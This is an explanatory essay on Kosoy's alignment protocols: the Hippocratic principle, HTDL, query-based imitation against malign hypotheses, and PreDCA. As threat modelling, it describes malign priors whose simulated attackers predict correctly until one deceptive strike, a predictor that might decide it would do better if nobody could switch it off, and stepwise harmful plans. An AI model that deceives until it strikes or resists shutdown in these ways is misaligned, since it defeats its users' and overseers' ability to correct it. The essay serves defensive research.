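Kosoy argued that the bound is achievable. The argument treats the user's beliefs as a list of answers to possible questions. If the AI draws questions at random from a fixed distribution and predicts the answers correctly, it learns something about the user that doesn't depend on its prior. For example, an AI with an error rate of 1 percent or more would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting all of 300 random questions right. The AI can then restrict itself to actions that this kind of evidence shows to be safe. If it never finds a model that predicts the answers, it may be of little use, but it can stay safe by following the baseline.

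If this worked, designers could use algorithms that nobody fully understands. The AI would produce a formal certificate of safety for each action, and people would need to trust only the program that checks the certificates. The untrusted part might still do harm without taking any official action, for instance by creating a hostile program on the computer it uses. Kosoy thought Turing reinforcement learning, where running a program counts as an action, could prevent this if the core of the AI was too weak to create such a program on its own.

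She also gave an argument against feasibility. In the dialogue protocol, the AI has to argue against its own annotations, because a user may accept a misleading explanation until they hear the rebuttal. Even if the AI becomes certain of how Dana would answer a question, it can't, in the worst case, become certain that no rebuttal would change her answer. Random testing doesn't help much. If one rebuttal in a million would change Dana's mind, 300 random ones will almost surely miss it, though an opponent who searches for strong arguments might find it. If the protocol needs debate, the bound seems unachievable.

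### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed a related condition, the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not, in expectation according to the user's beliefs, make things worse than if the user handled them alone. She motivated it with a choice between running an existing Hippocratic AI and continuing to think about other designs. The principle implies that, by the user's beliefs, running the AI is at least as good as continuing to think.

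The formal version returns to the delegative setting. There is a single set of input and output channels, like one keyboard, and the AI decides at each moment whether it or the user controls them. Let υ (upsilon) stand for a possible universe, ζ (zeta) for the AI's prior over universes, and T for an event that is certain to happen and marks when the outcome is measured. V(T) is how good the state after T is from the user's point of view in that universe. The principle requires, for every T,

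E over υ from ζ of [ E(V(T) if the user acts alone) − E(V(T) under the AI's policy) ]⁺ ≤ ε

where ε is a small number and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

Because of the plus sign, a gain in one universe can't make up for a loss in another. Suppose the AI has a plan that would raise the value from 0.5 to 0.7 in a universe with probability 90 percent, and lower it from 0.5 to 0.1 in a universe with probability 10 percent. On average the plan gains 0.14. But the left side of the formula is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so if ε is 0.01, the AI can't carry out the plan. The AI can always delegate instead, which makes the difference zero in every universe.

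The formula is weaker than the dangerousness bound in one respect. Dangerousness was supposed to stay low in any world that meets the basic assumptions, but the formula averages over the AI's prior. With ε at 0.01, the AI could lose everything in a universe to which it assigns a probability below 1 percent. Averaging may make the principle easier to satisfy, but it also makes the choice of prior matter more.

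A reader noticed that the principle resembles non-obstruction, the condition that switching on an AI must not reduce a person's ability to achieve any of a range of goals. Kosoy agreed, and said that a Hippocratic AI has to be non-obstructive continuously, for all the goals and beliefs the user could plausibly have given what the AI knows. Strict non-obstruction can block useful help. Suppose Dana doesn't yet know which of two things she wants. Her current plan is worth 1 if she wants the first and 0.4 if she wants the second, while the AI's plan is worth 0.99 and 0.9. Non-obstruction rules out the AI's plan because it makes the first goal slightly harder to achieve. The Hippocratic principle allows it because Dana's uncertainty is part of how she values the outcome. If she thinks both cases are equally likely, the AI's plan raises the value from 0.7 to 0.945.

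### Improving on the user an hour at a time

An AI that always delegates to the user satisfies the principle but adds nothing. To show that an AI could do better, Kosoy outlined Hippocratic timeline-driven learning (HTDL). The user has a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against malign AI. As they work, they report a timeline, which gives the probabilities that they will have succeeded or failed by any future time if they carry on alone. The AI learns to predict what the user would do and what they would report. A report may be false because someone has manipulated the user or hacked the input channel, and the protocol counts any such corruption as failure.

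The AI then quantilizes, using the user's own behaviour as the trusted distribution. Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, shows why this is needed with the example of a user who plays a round of Russian roulette when the AI delegates, and survives. The AI shouldn't conclude that the game is safe and arrange more rounds. Delegative reinforcement learning avoids this case by assuming that the advisor never enters a trap, but the user in HTDL might.

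In his example, the user reports a 99 percent chance of not failing within the next hour. If that is accurate, at most 1 percent of the ways the user might spend the hour are fatal. The AI draws five possible hours from its model of the user and chooses the one it expects to lead to the most optimistic report. Even if the AI mistakes roulette for the best option, it can choose roulette only if one of the five draws includes it, so the risk is at most 5 percent.

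Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the gain. Say the user gives the whole task a 20 percent chance of success. If the chosen hour would raise this to 25 percent, the true chance is at least 0.95 × 25 = 23.75 percent, and the AI takes over for the hour. If it would raise the figure only to 21 percent, the lower bound is 19.95 percent, below the original 20, so the AI delegates. After each hour the user reports again and the AI recalculates. Four successful hours could raise the reported chance from 20 to 40 percent. The risk of a fatal mistake during those hours would be at most about 19 percent, so the overall chance of success would be at least 32 percent.

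The manoeuvres have to be short because people usually want help with tasks they expect to fail at. Suppose 10 percent of the ways a project could go end in corruption and a false, glowing report. An AI that quantilized over the whole project and chose from the tenth with the best reports might choose only corrupted outcomes. The user is unlikely to fail within one hour, so a better report at the end of that hour is probably genuine.

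The worry about repeated quantilization also applies here, because the AI makes a new draw every hour. One reader suggested that a powerful AI that thought it best to turn off the stars could do so through a series of actions that each looked harmless. Kosoy answered that the AI in HTDL aims each manoeuvre only at the user's evaluation when that manoeuvre ends, so it has no such long-term goal. The reader accepted this, but pointed out that it relies heavily on the user's estimates.

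People are bad at estimating small probabilities. If the user's real chance of a fatal mistake in the next hour is 10 percent rather than 1 percent, the best of five draws has up to a 41 percent chance of being fatal. Kosoy has nevertheless relaxed her assumptions a good deal since 2017. As she noted in a comment on Byrnes's essay, HTDL assumes less about the user than DIRL or delegative reinforcement learning assumes about the advisor. She presented HTDL as proof that the principle is feasible and expected better algorithms to exist, for example ones that assume the user is roughly rational.

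### Users with mistaken beliefs

Chess programs beat people partly by making moves people think are bad. A reader worried that a Hippocratic AI would have to avoid such moves and could only go through situations the user recognizes as good.

Kosoy replied that anyone deciding whether to run an AI can only go by their own beliefs, but those beliefs can include reasons to trust the AI. Someone who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game knows that it is a good move, even if they can't see why. She conceded that HTDL would play worse than an unconstrained program. It would keep steering towards positions that the user likes but would need luck to reach, so it should play much better than the user. That might not be enough to compete with an unaligned AI, but she thought it might be good enough.

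Kosoy's answer covers users who know the limits of their own judgement, but it gives less protection to users who are mistaken. Suppose Dana believes that swelling means her knee is healing, and the AI has a treatment that would reduce the swelling. If the AI used it, she would think for the first few weeks that her knee was getting worse. The principle has to hold for every time T, including times in the first week, so the AI may have to withhold the treatment until it can show her evidence that she is mistaken.

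The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If Dana wrongly thinks that a drug is harmless, the principle gives the AI no reason to avoid it. The AI might still avoid it, because within the limits of the principle it tries to maximize its estimate of her actual utility. But that depends on the AI knowing more than she does, and Kosoy wanted a second requirement because the AI might know too little. So under the principle, running the AI is a reasonable decision given what the user believes, but it could still turn out badly.

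### Accepting correction

Researchers at MIRI introduced the term "corrigibility" for the property of an AI that doesn't resist changes by its designers. Designers want to be able to correct an AI because they may have made mistakes in building it. But Kosoy argues that if a mistake can ruin the AI's alignment, it could presumably ruin its corrigibility too. Designers therefore have to assume they got some part right, and corrigibility means little until they specify which part.

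In the Hippocratic principle, that part is the AI's information about the user's behaviour and preferences, which has to be reliable but can be incomplete. The AI may resist a change only if it can conclude with high confidence that resisting is harmless. It can't reach that conclusion if the change is an improvement and the information is reliable. To prevent an upgrade, an HTDL agent would also need a strategy that stayed close to the user's normal behaviour and ended with the user giving a favourable report. Kosoy thought it quite unlikely that such a strategy exists.

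Byrnes was suspicious of this kind of argument, in which an AI that scores well on the right objective turns out to be corrigible as a by-product. He couldn't point to a specific flaw, but corrigibility seemed to him to have been "magically pulled out of a hat". Kosoy compared the argument to proofs in cryptography, which show that a protocol is secure against every possible attack without listing the attacks. She added that such proofs take a lot of work and still rest on unproven assumptions.

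### The predictor inside the protocol

In HTDL, those assumptions mostly concern the AI's predictions of what the user will do and how the user will later judge the result. Byrnes thinks the system would be safe if both predictions were accurate, and he likes that the argument tolerates small errors. His main doubt is about what kind of AI could make such accurate predictions. Suppose the user is writing about AI alignment and about to type a new idea. To predict how the user will eventually judge that idea, the AI must already have thought of it and worked through its consequences.

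An AI this inventive would have to plan its own thinking in the way Byrnes considers dangerous. To predict the work of someone who invents microscopes, it might decide to study an abstract branch of mathematics because it might be connected with lenses. It might also conclude that it would understand more if nobody could switch it off. The danger would then arise inside the predictor, before HTDL used any of its predictions. Kosoy replied that her framework represents this problem as malign hypotheses in the AI's prior. This helps researchers locate the problem, but her outline of HTDL includes no way to remove such hypotheses. Her 2022 protocol, PreDCA, is meant to remove them, and in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* she suggests adding the Hippocratic principle to PreDCA to prevent catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance.

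Even a predictor with no goals of its own may be a poor guide to what the user would do. A common way to restrain an AI system is to penalize it for departing from a model that predicts a trusted policy. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* shows that if this model is a Bayesian predictor, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent. Current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment in fine-tuning a language model gave some evidence that the problem could matter in practice.

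The result doesn't carry over directly to quantilization, which is stricter than such a penalty because it limits how much more likely any option can become. But HTDL also draws its options from a prediction of the user. Suppose the user would make a fatal mistake in one hour out of a million, but the AI, unsure how they behave in unfamiliar circumstances, estimates the chance at 2 percent. The best of five draws could then be fatal almost 10 percent of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which would give the AI a reason to hold back when it is uncertain about the user.

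## Asking when hypotheses disagree

A program that predicts people well enough for HTDL has to choose among many hypotheses about them. Some of these may be malign, meaning that they contain an agent with its own goals. Evidence may not rule out a malign hypothesis in time, because its predictions can all be correct until the agent attacks. A program that can delegate can defend against this by asking the advisor whenever the leading hypotheses disagree.

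### Predictions from another universe

The Solomonoff prior treats every program as a hypothesis and gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2^(−n). Suppose an AI with this prior has to predict what a person will type. The obvious program simulates the laws of physics and then picks out the person's keyboard. The laws may be short, but specifying where the keyboard is in the universe takes many more bits.

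Another program simulates a different universe with simple laws, where intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants work out that an AI somewhere may be using a simplicity prior to make important decisions. They locate the keyboard themselves and write their predictions where a short program would read them. They predict correctly for years, because errors would discredit the program, and then make one false prediction that gets the AI to do what they want.

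This roundabout program may be the shorter one. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the analogy of a clumsy programming language in which the shortest way to do anything is to pass Python code to a built-in command. The shortest programs then bypass any safety features the clumsy language has. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long and the malign one is 990, the malign one starts with 1,024 times the weight, and that ratio stays the same as long as both predict correctly.

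Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because the attackers never touch the AI's world and influence the AI only through its beliefs about them. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist traces the argument to a 2016 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and says it never made sense to them. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth describes his earlier objection that if sound reasoning leads the AI to believe it may be in a simulation, people should believe it too, and there is no attack. Wyeth partly changed his mind after talking to Kosoy and others.

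DIRL protects against such attacks only in the limit of long time scales. How quickly this protection takes effect depends on the prior, and *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does not bound the damage an adversary could do by controlling part of that prior. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 2^(−100), Kosoy's argument for Bayesian agents guarantees nothing until their average shortfall is below one part in 10^30.

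### An imitator that asks

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) works out the defence for an AI that only imitates its advisor, whom the paper calls the demonstrator. The AI's hypotheses are models of the advisor, and one of them must be exactly true. The world never resets, so mistakes can be permanent. At each step the AI does the following.

1. It updates the probability of each hypothesis on the choices it has seen the advisor make.
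2. It ranks the hypotheses and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it, and takes the action with that probability. If the hypotheses disagree, these numbers add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the AI lets the advisor choose. This is a query, the equivalent of delegation in Kosoy's protocols.

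Let w be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. It stays among the leading hypotheses forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, so α should be far below w. If θ is the chance of a query at a given step and |A| the number of actions, then

E[sum of θ³ over all steps] ≤ |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

The bound implies that the expected number of queries in T steps is at most a constant times T^(2/3), the same rate as for delegations in DIRL. It doesn't cap the total number of queries. If θ at step n were 1/√n, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the AI would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and never stop asking.

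In practice the rule can do much better than the bound. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 hypotheses about her habits. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged 487 queries per run, and no client quit. Three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4 percent of the recommendations.

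### The email about the savings

Suppose an AI pays Dana's bills by imitating her. It has three hypotheses about what she would do, and α is 0.01.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Pays an ordinary bill | Sends her savings to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.3 | 90% | 1% |
| Hesitant | 0.1 | 50% | 1% |
| Malign | 0.6 | 90% | 99.9% |

On the first day, the lowest probability any hypothesis gives to paying a bill is 50 percent, and the lowest for leaving it is 10 percent. The AI therefore pays with probability 50 percent, leaves the bill with probability 10 percent, and asks Dana with the remaining 40 percent. If she leaves the first bill it asks about and pays the next seven, the hesitant hypothesis falls to 0.9 percent, below the threshold, and the AI drops it. With one bill a day, these eight questions take about 20 days on average.

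The two remaining hypotheses agree about ordinary bills, so the AI stops asking. The malign hypothesis stays twice as probable as the true one no matter how many ordinary bills arrive.

On day 400, an email arrives requesting Dana's savings. The lowest probability is now 1 percent for sending them and 0.1 percent for refusing, so the AI asks Dana with a probability of 98.9 percent. She refuses. Her refusal was almost impossible under the malign hypothesis, whose probability falls from 66 percent to 0.2 percent. The hesitant hypothesis rises to 2.6 percent and rejoins the leaders, so the AI asks about a few more bills. The AI asks about the savings at the exact step where the malign hypothesis departs from the truth, before that hypothesis can do any harm.

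The savings still had a 2 percent chance of being sent, with 1 percent from the AI acting alone and 1 percent from Dana making the mistake when asked. An AI that averaged its hypotheses would have had a 66 percent chance of sending them. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading hypotheses, the rule can at most double the probability of an action at any one step. These factors multiply over time, so queries have to become rare for safety as well as convenience.

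Cohen and colleagues prove a general version, in which events that are extremely unlikely under the advisor stay unlikely under the imitator. The bound is very loose. With Dana's numbers, even for a single step, it puts no limit on the imitator's probability of causing events that she would cause with a probability above roughly 10^(−247). Cohen and colleagues think much tighter bounds are possible.

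The AI's safety depends on keeping the true hypothesis among the leading ones. In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the post in which Cohen announced the result, Koen Holtman imagined ten billion equally probable hypotheses. All but the true one produce perfect behavior until the same moment and then have the AI kill the advisor. If α is 10^(−4), the AI keeps only 10,000 hypotheses, which probably don't include the true one, and the advisor dies. If α is 10^(−11), the AI keeps them all and asks the advisor before acting.

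### What Kosoy recognized

On 18 February 2021, the day the post appeared, Kosoy commented that asking when plausible hypotheses disagree was exactly the method used in her delegative reinforcement learning paper and in DIRL. She described DIRL as essentially imitation with the noise removed.

Cohen wanted to compare how likely the advisor and the AI are to do something unsafe. Kosoy answered that in DIRL the advisor's chance of an unsafe action in any round is about e^(−β), while the AI's chance over its whole time scale t is at most about t^(2/3)/β. In the earlier three-action example, the first is practically zero and the second is 10 percent. Cohen's imitator stays closer to its advisor and needs no assumption that the advisor is rational. Kosoy attributed the difference to her goal of an AI that performs nearly optimally even though its advisor doesn't.

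She also pointed out an attack that the imitator doesn't prevent. A malign hypothesis might do harm through the physical side effects of running it on a computer, regardless of what it predicts. The best remedy she knew was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

### How many questions

Christiano asked how the number of queries depends on the prior. In his hard case there are N hypotheses and N dangerous decisions, and at each decision one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. At one of these decisions, the hypothesis that disagrees is the true one, and following the majority would cause a catastrophe. The AI can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask every time. That takes N queries, or one divided by the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, the AI would need far too many queries for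 this to be practical.

Kosoy sketched a solution for two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that predict with certainty. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ, that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε, and that asking is always safe. The AI acts on a prediction only if the hypotheses behind it outweigh the opposing ones by more than ε, or if no hypothesis opposes it. Malign hypotheses can't produce such a lead by themselves. At first, each query refutes about half of the remaining weight, so about log(1/ε) queries bring it down to around ε. After that, a query may refute only one hypothesis of weight δ, and there are at most about ε/δ of those. The total is roughly

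log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε at one in a thousand and δ at one in a million, this is about a thousand queries, nearly all from the second term.

In reply, Christiano agreed that this settled the question for advisors who don't act at random. For those who do, he expected (ε/δ)². But he thought ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more. That would only require a malign model to be 100 bits shorter than the intended one, a tiny difference between models of a trillion bits. At a billion queries a second, 2^100 queries would take 40 trillion years.

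Cohen thought the ratio was probably small. He argued that a malign model has to compute the truth and also determine when to deviate from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, since a short program may write a long one and then run it. He added that if Cohen were right, designers could use the simplest model and wouldn't need queries. Cohen accepted that last point and said he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

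He also noted that one malign hypothesis with a huge weight takes only one query to expose. The AI needs many queries only if many malign hypotheses strike at different times, and none of them gains by choosing a worse moment just to use up the queries the advisor is willing to answer. Christiano replied that if a billion of them compete and the AI can make only a billion queries, the user should still expect a loss about as bad as the billionth-best opportunity allows. I think that answer holds unless the billionth-best opportunity is harmless, which nobody has shown.

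Kosoy at first argued that a very large ratio would mean people really do live in a malign simulation. She withdrew the argument because attackers choose to simulate AIs at moments worth attacking, which gives the malign hypothesis a short explanation of why the AI finds itself at such a moment. She suggested a prior that allows long but easily computed rules for locating the AI in its universe, so that this shorter explanation would give the malign hypothesis little advantage. Christiano feared that attackers would exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought most flaws would affect the malign and true hypotheses about equally.

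### One best hypothesis

Christiano's second concern was that training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis. Such a search may return the malign model and never find the true one, so the AI would have no other hypothesis to compare it with. Running all the serious candidates could multiply the computation needed for every prediction by ε/δ.

Kosoy replied that a malign model must distinguish the truth from the false answer it will give, so an efficient algorithm can consider more than one hypothesis. She suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen accepted that concern and claimed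 a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

Christiano also asked whether waiting for an answer is safe if every aligned AI stops to ask at the same time. Kosoy would start with a single AI project and have it work out how to organize the rest.

### Later results on asking for help

Later work mostly changes the assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general any algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, both the regret and the rate of queries can fall to zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the agent ask whenever its situation is too far from those it has already asked about. That could catch a malign hypothesis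 that causes harm in unusual situations, but probably not one that causes harm in situations that look ordinary.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of harm by the estimate of the most cautious plausible hypothesis. The bound still requires the true hypothesis to have some prior weight.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) assumes that at least s of k models are safe, instead of giving the models prior weights. The algorithm draws an answer from a random model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all k. After a fixed number of rejected draws, it abstains. If we assume that two of Dana's three hypotheses are safe and allow one draw, the algorithm has a 1 percent chance of sending her savings, a 50 percent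 chance of refusing and a 49 percent chance of abstaining. The method avoids the ratio ε/δ, but someone has to supply a set of models of which at least s are safe.

None of these results bounds the ratio itself. Abram Demski wrote in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that nobody knew how to show that a malign model must be more complex than an honest one, and that there would be no inner alignment problem if they did. Nobody seems to have published such a bound since. In PreDCA, Kosoy tries to remove malign hypotheses directly by looking at who created the AI in each hypothesis.

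## PreDCA: identifying the user and the user's goals

In PreDCA, which Kosoy outlined in 2022, the AI builds a model of the whole world, works out which agents created the AI, infers what they wanted and pursues that. It sees no reward and has no advisor. In all the earlier protocols, the AI learns from a person while it runs, by handing over a decision, asking a question or reading a report. PreDCA doesn't require this, though the AI might still ask someone a question if the answer would help it serve the goals it has inferred.

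Under each hypothesis in its prior, the AI takes the three steps in the protocol's name: precursor detection, classification and assistance.

1. It looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing.
2. It classifies them. If one seems to be an attacker who is simulating the AI, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it picks out the humans.
3. It infers what those humans want and combines their goals into one.

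To do this, the AI has to tell which programs are running in a hypothesized world, which of them are agents, and what each agent wants. Kosoy takes the tools from infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she developed with Appel. PreDCA is an informal outline, and she has proved no theorem about it.

### A world with the AI inside it

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses hypotheses about what it will observe after each of its actions, and takes its own existence for granted. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) points out that such an agent can't consider where it came from, so it can't favour a theory like evolution for explaining why it exists. It also couldn't look for its precursors.

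The agent also gives itself a special place in the universe. Suppose someone covers its camera with a towel and every pixel goes black. From the agent's point of view this is a very simple event, so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever the camera goes black is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis because the laws would have to mention one particular camera.

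Physicalist hypotheses describe the world from outside, and the agent has to find itself in it. As Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothesized universe for places where that code is running. It expects to observe whatever inputs the code receives there, and it can more or less ignore a universe in which its code never runs.

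The AI can search for other programs in the same way, including people, since this theory treats a person as a program. This search depends on what it means for a universe to run a program.

### When the world runs a program

A physicalist hypothesis covers two things at once, the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. Mathematics settles what each program returns, but an AI with limited time doesn't know most of the answers and has to treat them as uncertain. Formally, the hypothesis is a set of joint probability distributions

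Θ ∈ □(Γ × Φ)

where Φ contains the possible physical states, Γ contains the possible lists of program outputs, and □ means that Θ is a set of distributions of the kind infra-Bayesianism uses.

Suppose a program tests whether 2^82,589,933 − 1, a number with almost 25 million digits, is prime. An AI that has never run the test can consider both answers. In one hypothesized world, a screen shows "prime" if the program returns true and "composite" if it returns false. Something in this world is running the program, because the screen would show a different word if the program had returned a different answer. If nothing physical depended on the answer, the AI would have no grounds for thinking that the program was running.

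The bridge transform formalizes this test. It adds to each pair of an output list and a physical state a set α of output lists that are physically indistinguishable from the true one. If a program has the same output in every list in α, the world contains that output, and the program counts as running. Kosoy and Appel allow a set α only if replacing the true list with any other member of α doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

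The result is easy to state for a single program that returns 0 or 1. Each output gives a probability distribution over physical states. Let d be the total variation distance between these two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. Then

P(program is not running) ≤ 1 − d

and no tighter bound holds in general. If the screen always shows the answer, d is 1 and the program is certainly running. Suppose instead that a technician runs the test with a probability of 30 percent and otherwise leaves the screen blank. The two distributions then differ only in that 30 percent, so d is 0.3, and the chance that nobody runs the program is at most 70 percent. The transform never proves that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the world might reveal a detail that depends on it.

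The test relies on infra-Bayesian uncertainty. If each hypothesis were a single probability distribution, the transform would treat nearly every program as running. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2. The answer is always yes, because no other result is possible.

One reader objected that the transform detects which programs' outputs the world has information about, whether or not the world runs those programs. For example, one program might search for a contradiction in a set of axioms while another searches for a proof that there is none, with exactly one of them bound to succeed. If the world runs only the first, a different answer from the second would still mean a different world, because each answer determines the other. The reader wondered whether the transform could therefore detect people whom the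 world never simulates. A program could simulate a person who gets an electric shock if the axioms turn out to be contradictory, and return whether the person screamed. Its output would match that of a plain search for a contradiction, so the transform might detect the simulation in a world that runs only the search.

Kosoy replied that a world with a person in it contains, besides that one bit, everything else the person does along the way. The transform would not find those outputs in a computer that only searches for contradictions. This seems good enough for PreDCA, which has to find agents, because an agent produces many outputs that a simpler program is unlikely to share.

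### Who could have prevented the AI

Suppose a hypothesis Θ describes a world containing the AI, G, and another agent, H. Kosoy calls H a precursor of G if there is a policy σ such that G's source code would not run if H followed σ.

Suppose Dana buys an AI and switches it on. She could have left it off, so she is a precursor. So are the engineer who wrote its code and Dana's mother, who could have decided not to have children. The definition is so broad that it may include every human who lived before the AI and some of their evolutionary ancestors. But it excludes anything that exists only because of what the AI does, such as an assistant program the AI later writes.

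The definition fails when a hypothesis is too definite. A counterfactual in infra-Bayesianism keeps the possibilities that satisfy a condition and discards the rest. This works for the AI's own future actions, because its hypotheses leave those open. But suppose Θ already implies that Dana starts the AI on 3 May. Θ then contains no possibility in which she leaves the AI off, so the counterfactual produces a hypothesis with a total probability of zero, and there is no world left in which to check whether the AI runs. The AI would therefore fail to recognize Dana as a precursor.

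Kosoy thought such hypotheses might not matter much. Fixing Dana's decision in advance might take so much extra description that they would have little weight in the prior. Her decision might also depend on how she expected the AI to behave, just as the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem depend on how the player is expected to choose, and then the definition works. However, a hypothesis can't leave open whether she starts the AI, because an agent that plans for the worst case would assume that she doesn't, and its actions would then make no difference.

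Kosoy fixes this by also examining coarser hypotheses, provided they are not much more complex to describe than Θ. A coarser hypothesis permits everything Θ permits and more. For example, it might drop the claim about what Dana did on 3 May but keep the claim that the AI runs only if she starts it. The counterfactual now makes sense, and under it the AI doesn't run, so Dana is a precursor.

Kosoy later suggested using all the coarsenings of Θ at once. The AI takes the part of its simplicity prior that consists of these coarsenings (including Θ itself), applies the counterfactual to it, and rescales what remains. If Θ had a weight of 0.004 and the only other coarsening had 0.001, the counterfactual would eliminate Θ, and rescaling would raise the other's weight to 1.

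A coarsening can also be too vague. A hypothesis that permits anything is very simple, but it doesn't imply that the AI needed Dana. Kosoy doesn't prove that the method finds the right balance, and she listed possible conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor among her main worries about PreDCA.

### Measuring how well an agent pursues a goal

Once the AI has found a program, it needs to know whether the program is an agent and what its goal is. Kosoy's measure compares the program with random behaviour. For an agent G and a utility function U,

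g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as G does]

The measure is in bits. If half of the policies drawn at random from a fixed baseline distribution do at least as well as G, then g is 1, and if one in 1,024 does, g is 10.

A high g isn't enough to identify a goal, because anything is excellent at some goal that someone invents to fit it. So the AI also penalizes complexity. Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The probability that G is pursuing U is then

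Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as G does]

Taking logarithms turns this into a score, g(G|U) − K(U). Suppose a program's goal takes 10 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2^30 achieves it as well as the program does. The score is 30 − 10 = 20, so the program looks like an agent. A table is also very good at producing exactly its own entries, but that goal takes a long description. If it takes 1,000 bits and one random policy in 2^900 does as well, the score is 900 − 1,000 = −100, so the table doesn't look like an agent.

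The AI uses the same score to decide which program a person is. Infinitely many programs would produce the actions Dana has taken, and they differ in what they would do in other situations. The AI picks the one with the highest score.

Nobody can compute K exactly in general. Kosoy intends these formulas to define what the AI should try to estimate, and leaves the algorithm for later.

### A goal that merely copies the agent

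One reader worried that a long enough record of a person's behaviour would lead the formula to pick an absurd goal, "act exactly like this brain". Describing a brain takes an enormous number of bits, but that number stays fixed as the record grows, while each further action makes the match with the brain less likely to be a coincidence.

Suppose Dana buys fruit one piece at a time at a stall with 32 kinds, 8 of them red, and always picks a red one. A policy that picks at random has a one in four chance of picking red each time, so each purchase adds 2 bits to g for the goal of buying red fruit. If that goal takes 15 bits to describe, its score after n purchases is 2n − 15. Suppose also that a program of 1,000 bits determines exactly which fruit she picks. A random policy has a one in 32 chance of matching each choice, so each purchase adds 5 bits for the goal of acting exactly like that program,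 which scores 5n − 1,000. This score is far lower at first, but it exceeds the score for buying red fruit from the 329th purchase onwards.

The trouble arises because the baseline treats all sequences of choices as equally likely. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* instead recommends a simplicity prior over policies, in which a policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a probability of at least about 2^(−1,000). With this prior as the baseline, g can't exceed about 1,000 for Dana's program, however much fruit she buys. The goal of copying the program takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so it scores roughly zero.

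The new baseline also lowers the score of red fruit, because the policy "always pick red" is so short that random policies often follow it. To score well, a goal has to be easy to state and hard to achieve. If the rules and aim of chess take 500 bits and one policy in 2^800 plays as well as Dana, the goal of winning at chess scores 800 − 500 = 300.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses this calculation to answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that an agent's goals can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. They reasoned roughly that every policy is optimal for the goal of following exactly that policy. Kosoy replies that such contrived goals typically score close to zero, while a real agent has some goal that scores much higher.

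Even after contrived goals are excluded, several goals can fit the same behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that if the same ideal policy is optimal for two utility functions, they must agree in all important respects. In the discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she conceded that this is false as stated. An agent's policy remains optimal if its utility function is changed to make everything worthless after some action the agent never takes. For example, if Dana would never move abroad, her behaviour fits a goal that values life abroad nearly as much as life at home, but it also fits one that gives life abroad no value. The complexity penalty favours the simpler goal, which may not be hers. The difference could matter if an AI can arrange a much better life abroad than she could. Kosoy suggested ways to fix the conjecture.

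### Thoughts as well as actions

People's actions may not be enough to show what they value. In dialogic reinforcement learning, the AI could ask Dana whether she avoids her painkillers because she hates feeling drowsy or because she wrongly believes they are addictive. An AI using PreDCA has to find this out in some other way.

Kosoy answers that an agent's policy includes more than its outward behaviour. She suspects that human consciousness plays the role of the computer on which the agent runs programs in Turing reinforcement learning. On this view, when Dana imagines a drowsy afternoon or thinks about what addiction would do to her, she is using the computer, and this counts as part of her policy. The two versions of Dana behave alike but think differently, so they are different agents.

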